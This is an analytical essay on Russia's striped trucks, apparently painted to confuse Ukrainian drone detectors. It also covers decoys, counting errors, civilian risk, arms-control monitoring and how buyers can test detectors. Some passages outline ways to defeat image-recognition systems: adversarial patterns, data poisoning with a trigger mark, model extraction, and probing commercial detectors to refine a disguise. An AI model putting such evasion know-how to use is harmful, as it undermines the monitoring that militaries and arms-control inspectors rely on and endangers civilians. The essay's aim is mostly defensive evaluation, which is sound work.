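In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white stripes appeared on social media. Experts soon suggested that Russia had painted them to confuse image-recognition software on Ukrainian drones. If so, this is a rare wartime attempt to hide vehicles from such software. Nobody has published measurements of whether the stripes work.

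### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KamAZ, and two patterns, one with roughly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. On some trucks the white seems to lie directly over the standard dark green. The photographs don't show how many trucks Russia has painted or which roads they use. The location of one photographed KamAZ is unknown, according to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026).

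The idea that the paint is meant to confuse drone AI is an inference. Outside experts told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) that the stripes were unlikely to be meant to hide trucks from people, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). The closest thing to a Russian explanation in these reports is a post by the Ukrainian commentator Anton Gerashchenko, who attributes the drone AI explanation to Russian military Telegram channels. The inference is reasonable because the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people and appeared just as Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on supply routes.

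Russia's reported truck losses gave it good reason to try something cheap. The Ukrainian general staff reported 483 trucks destroyed on 30 May, 524 on 31 May and 384 on 1 June. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is losing so many trucks it’s now eyeing Cold War scrap* points out that the average of about 463 a day is more than five times the average since February 2022. These totals can't show whether the stripes helped, because they don't separate striped trucks from plain ones, or trucks found by software from trucks found by a person.

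Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way". United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports the claim without figures. Kolesnyk has an obvious interest in making it, and strikes by human-piloted drones don't show whether an automated detector can find striped trucks. Strike videos are no better as evidence, since they leave out the trucks that drones missed.

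A Ukrainian unit could measure how stripes affect detection with recordings it already has. Analysts would mark every striped and plain truck in the raw video by eye, then count how many of each the detector had found. If the detector finds 70% of plain trucks and 50% of striped ones, about 93 separate trucks of each kind would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The two groups would have to be filmed on similar roads, from similar heights and in similar light.

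It is also unclear how much of the searching the software does. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The Hornet, an American-made explosive drone in use since spring 2026, lets an operator confirm or adjust targets that its software may already have picked out, and one operator can supervise several Hornets. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote human operators, but the Ukrainian defence ministry also describes systems that find a target and act on it without an operator. Newdick presumes that the paint is for the search phase. An operator who watches the video all the way to the target will see a striped truck.

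The paint's effect also depends on the camera's height. The reports give no stripe width, but if each stripe were 25 cm wide, each pixel from the simulated drone camera that Shrestha and colleagues used would cover more than a stripe's width at heights above about 180 metres. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, the stripes would mostly merge into grey, perhaps with some faint false stripes. The truck in the image would then be paler than usual, a much smaller change for a detector to handle than the photographs suggest.

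### Unfamiliar patterns and computed ones

Todd Humphreys, who works on aerospace and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the model. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave a similar explanation. Russian vehicles often share paint schemes and markings, so a model learns to associate these with the vehicles and may do worse when they are missing.

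Someone can paint an unfamiliar pattern without running a detector, and no report suggests that Russia optimised its stripes against any model.

The random controls in earlier experiments suggest that unfamiliarity alone usually disrupts a model less than a pattern computed for that model. But the effect varies greatly between models. Zhu and colleagues' randomly shaped metal stickers hardly affected one thermal detector but hid a simulated car from another half the time. None of these controls used broad stripes over a whole truck.

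Unfamiliar markings may even help the detector. A striped truck still has a truck's outline, wheels and shadow, and Shrestha and colleagues found that adding a plain grey square to a truck's roof often helped a model outline the truck. High contrast between the truck and a dark road could also help.

Stripes have one practical advantage over computed patterns in that the painter needs no access to the opponent's software or to a similar model.

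Even if dazzle paint worked at sea, that would not show that similar stripes can fool detection software. The artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course through a periscope. The crews could still see the ship. A detector that looks for trucks doesn't need to judge their range or course.

Russia's earlier use of tyres is a closer precedent. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers with old tyres on their wings and fuselages. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick takes this remark to confirm Russia's purpose. Moore gave the example in a talk about AI models and data and cited no figures, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it did.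 A car tyre about 65 cm across covers roughly two pixels in a good commercial satellite image. That is enough to change the texture of a wing, and wings were among the areas to which the detectors in Guo and colleagues' study were most sensitive.

### How long a new paint scheme lasts

Experts expect any one paint scheme to have a short useful life. In *Zebra Trucks*, the original RFE/RL report, Chapple says this of every vivid pattern. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys explains that the model would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted trucks.

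Developers can make those images without battlefield photographs by adding stripes to a three-dimensional model of a truck and rendering it from every angle, much as researchers do when they compute camouflage. Newdick also notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment and add data from real use. Rendering and training might take hours or days, but the new model must then be tested and installed on the drones. Neither side has published how long this takes.

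If the retrained model has learned only one set of stripes, the painters may be able to fool it again with a new set. Moore warned that programmers could spend a great deal of time on such patterns and gain very little once another arrived. But a defender can train a detector to rely less on surface patterns in general. Wang and colleagues' ARMOR method does this for roof panels on cars, but whether it would work on fully painted trucks is still a guess.

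The stripes may become a liability once the model has been retrained. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. As an invented example, suppose that a plain truck has a 2% chance of being hit each day. Stripes reduce this to 1.5% for three weeks, until the other side retrains its model, and then raise it to 2.5% for another three weeks. Both trucks have a 43% chance of surviving all six weeks, because the later risk cancels the early gain. The driver therefore needs to know when to repaint, which is difficult because the other side will not announce that it has updated its model.

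Computed patterns lose effectiveness in the same way. A designer with access to the new model can calculate another pattern against it, but one without access must again rely on transfer. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues compare this contest with the one over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each new device prompted a countermeasure. The American armed forces adopted such equipment even when they knew that an enemy could defeat it. The comparison suggests that a detector can be worth having even if camouflage sometimes fools it, provided its owner can update it quickly.

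### Decoys and camouflage that changes

A decoy causes the opposite error. It has the features that the model learned from real vehicles, so the detector reports a vehicle that isn't there. Retraining helps less against a good decoy than against stripes, because the images may contain nothing that distinguishes the decoy from a real vehicle.

Ukraine uses decoys to protect its Patriot air defence systems. In the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, US Army air defence officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison explain that decoys made from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment are often convincing enough. Russian reconnaissance relies heavily on cheap drones because expensive ones are easily shot down, and electronic interference also limits the cheap drones' video to a low resolution. Crews stay near the decoys, move them about and tend to them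 after a strike, so the site looks occupied.

As evidence of success, the officers cite Russia's claims to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. Strikes on decoys could explain the excess, but so could exaggeration or counting single launchers or radars as whole systems. The figures therefore can't show how many decoys Russia hit.

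Alexander and Burlison expect weapons with automatic target recognition to increase the need for such decoys. Decoys can make most of a detector's detections false. If an area contains 10 real launchers and 30 decoys, and a detector labels 90% of each as launchers, it draws 36 boxes that look correct. Only 9 contain launchers, so its precision is 25%, even though it missed only one real launcher. A person who checks the boxes in the same low-resolution video may do no better.

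Other sensors can expose a decoy, unless its makers have prepared for them. During an exercise in Germany, US soldiers put radio transmitters beside inflatable guns to give the opposing side's electronic warfare teams the signals they were looking for. The real guns were hidden elsewhere, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. This tactic could mislead any system that treats agreement between sensors as confirmation, because the same deception produces both the image and the signal. Historical cases in CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* suggest that deception works best when physical displays, signals and behaviour support one another. The aircraft outlines Russia has painted at its bases are much weaker decoys, since they cast no shadow and lack an aircraft's radar echo.

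Deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft in the US Army's new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026). A vehicle that moves and sends signals could be a more effective decoy than an inflatable one, particularly against software that uses movement to tell working vehicles from wrecks.

The Army is also testing camouflage that could adapt to changing landscapes. According to *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt* (Seck, 2026), its researchers took the idea from Arctic foxes, which are white in winter and brown in summer. This is traditional blending, which may work well against human observers but might do less against a detector trained on overhead images. In Fang and colleagues' tests, matching a car's colours to its surroundings had little effect by itself. Those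 tests did not include snow, though, and a dark truck on snow is probably easier to find than a white one. A surface that could change its pattern on command would let its owner replace a pattern as soon as it stopped working, but a seasonal colour change is far too slow for that.

### Wrong counts

Analysts often want to know how many vehicles are at a site and whether the number is rising. A detector gives them a count of boxes, C, which they can correct for its usual errors:

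N = C · p / r,

where N is the estimated number of vehicles, p is the precision and r is the recall. Both come from earlier tests, which may not have included camouflage.

Suppose a base holds 120 trucks and the detector has a recall of 90% on ordinary trucks, with no false detections. Camouflage lowers the true recall to 70%, so the detector finds 84 trucks. The analyst divides 84 by the old recall of 90% and reports 93 trucks. This estimate is 27 too low, yet it looks more careful than a plain count because it has been corrected for recall. If half the trucks later lose their camouflage, the average recall rises to 80% and the estimate rises to 107, and the analyst may conclude that 14 more trucks have arrived.

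An update to the detector can also produce a false trend. An analyst can check for this by running the new model on old images to see whether the earlier counts change. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Wrong counts are a good example, because armies have long hidden trucks and built dummies, but a number from software may reach a commander without any sign of how uncertain it is.

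False boxes also take time to check. At five seconds each, checking one million detections takes one person 1,389 hours, or about 174 eight-hour shifts. A 1% increase in detections would add almost 14 hours. The NGA's system already makes millions of detections a day, so a person can check only a small share of them. Extra false boxes may push real vehicles further down the queue, even if the detector found them.

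### Civilian vehicles

Attempts to find camouflaged trucks can put civilians at greater risk. The obvious response to missed vehicles is to lower the detector's confidence threshold, but this usually brings more false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a road carries 100 military trucks and 2,000 civilian lorries. At the usual threshold, the detector marks 90 of the trucks and 1% of the lorries, which is 20, so about 18% of the marked vehicles are civilian. A lower threshold finds five more trucks but marks 3% of the lorries, which is 40 more than before, and raises the civilian share to 39%.

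Newdick's idea of searching for stripes has a similar problem. Anything with those stripes may well be hostile at the front, as Newdick suggests. That is less certain on supply roads far behind the front, where lorries may carry hazard markings or advertisements and a fence can cast a striped shadow. A model trained on too few ordinary vehicles might learn to treat the stripes themselves as the target.

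Wrong labels can mislead people as well. If analysts know that camouflage sometimes makes the software label an army truck as a bus, they may suspect real buses. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The software's confidence score is weak evidence for this when the opponent may have disguised its vehicles, because the score's reliability depends on the images resembling those in the training set.

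Human authorisation is a safeguard here because a person can reject a box around a civilian lorry, but they need a clear enough picture and enough time to do so. If one operator supervises five drones and each proposes a target every 30 seconds, they have six seconds for each decision.

### Arms-control monitoring and commercial images

Satellite images are a common tool for checking compliance with arms-control agreements, as Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, told a conference on the nuclear test-ban treaty. He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists four threats to the AI models that help with this work:

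- Data poisoning corrupts the images used to train a model.
- Model evasion fools a finished model. Adversarial camouflage belongs here.
- Data inference reveals something about the training images.
- Model extraction copies a model, usually by sending it many images and studying its answers.

*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, returns to such threats and cites the aircraft patches of Adhikari and colleagues and the car panels of Du and colleagues alongside work on the other three threats. The four threats can support one another. A designer with a copy of the target model could rely less on transfer when computing camouflage. Someone who had poisoned the training images might teach a model to ignore vehicles with a simple mark, such as a large white square, which might remain visible at satellite resolution because it needs no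 fine detail.

Monitoring is somewhat better protected than battlefield search because inspectors often know which sites to watch, can wait for another image and have time to examine the images themselves. Concealment may also break the agreement. The two American-Soviet arms treaties of 1972, for example, banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by each side's own satellites and other sensors. A computed panel on a launcher's roof would be hard to explain as ordinary paint, so it could reveal an intention to cheat even if it fooled the software.

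The protection is weaker when monitors search a whole country for undeclared sites. People can't look at every image, so an analyst might never see a site that the software misses. The objects may also be large enough to carry a pattern that a satellite can record. At 30 cm per pixel, a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 670 pixels, compared with 44 for a roof panel 2 metres square. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues hid cars in simulation using patterns of about 360 blocks. Low resolution alone therefore doesn't rule out hiding a launcher with a pattern, though the simulation doesn't prove that it would work.

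Journalists, aid groups and other buyers of commercial imagery may be easier to mislead. Many may depend on automated detection because, according to the essay *AI and ISR*, there is now too much of this imagery for any group of analysts to process by eye. Some may buy only a list of detections or a daily count, with no raw images to check. The people they are watching can also buy the same services, whereas an army can keep its detector private. Someone hiding trucks could order pictures of them, see what the software reports and improve the disguise.

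### Three views of the threat

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take computed patterns. Adhikari and colleagues call them a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. Du and colleagues see a palpable threat to the software that processes satellite imagery. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated".

The three teams reached these views from very different tests. Adhikari and colleagues' digital results are a good reason to investigate further, but they don't support calling patches a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, particularly since nets also fool people.

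Du and colleagues' outdoor trial supports concern about low-flying drones, known sites and detectors that an opponent can inspect, but not their warning about satellites.

Hartnett and colleagues are right that harder conditions make these attacks much less reliable, but their trial used undersized prints, so it is weak evidence about what a well-prepared attacker could do. They may also have considered the threat too narrowly. If it includes any cheap physical change that can disturb automated analysis, tyres, decoys and perhaps stripes also count, and these need no computed pattern.

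Decoys and ordinary concealment seem to be a more pressing problem than computed patterns for anyone who relies on overhead images today. Armies already use both on a large scale, while none of the reports from Ukraine describes a computed pattern on a vehicle. That could change without anyone noticing, because when a pattern works, the detector marks nothing for an analyst to check. Computed patterns are also a greater threat to a user with one public model than to one who combines several models, sensors and human checks.

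### What buyers and operators can require

A buyer can start by asking for test results at the ground sample distance, viewing angle and image size that the system will use. The supplier should report recall and false alarms separately for trucks, cars and other classes, because a good average can hide poor results on the vehicles that matter. The tests should cover the final software, including any step that shrinks or compresses the images.

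For physical trials, the buyer can borrow trucks and photograph each one plain, with a tarpaulin, with unfamiliar stripes and with a computed pattern of the same size. The same flight should cover all four versions, so that light and altitude are similar for each. With 100 independent tests and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a small drop in recall. The trial should also include decoys and civilian vehicles of similar size.

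Suppliers often promise that they can retrain a model when a new pattern appears. A buyer can test this by painting a truck in a pattern the supplier has not seen, handing over a few dozen photographs and counting the days until an updated model is running on the buyer's equipment. The supplier should then repeat the earlier tests, because an update that finds every striped truck may also mark twice as many civilian lorries. The buyer also needs to know where new training images come from, since the defences proposed by He include quality control of both data and models.

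Operators need a plan for the days before an update is ready. They could send more images to people for review, rely more on radar or, if decoys are unlikely, treat automated counts as lower limits. Someone should have the authority to stop using the counts altogether. Commercial customers can ask the supplier to announce model changes, rerun old images with the new version and give them access to the raw images behind any count they intend to publish.

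Human review also needs testing. A supervisor can slip images of known vehicles, decoys and civilian lorries into the analysts' normal work and record how many they judge correctly. The test should include some images in which the software found nothing, and the analysts should have their usual picture quality and time limit. If they can't tell a wooden launcher from a real one in six seconds of low-resolution video, their approval adds little to the detector's decision, and the operator should get another image before acting on it.
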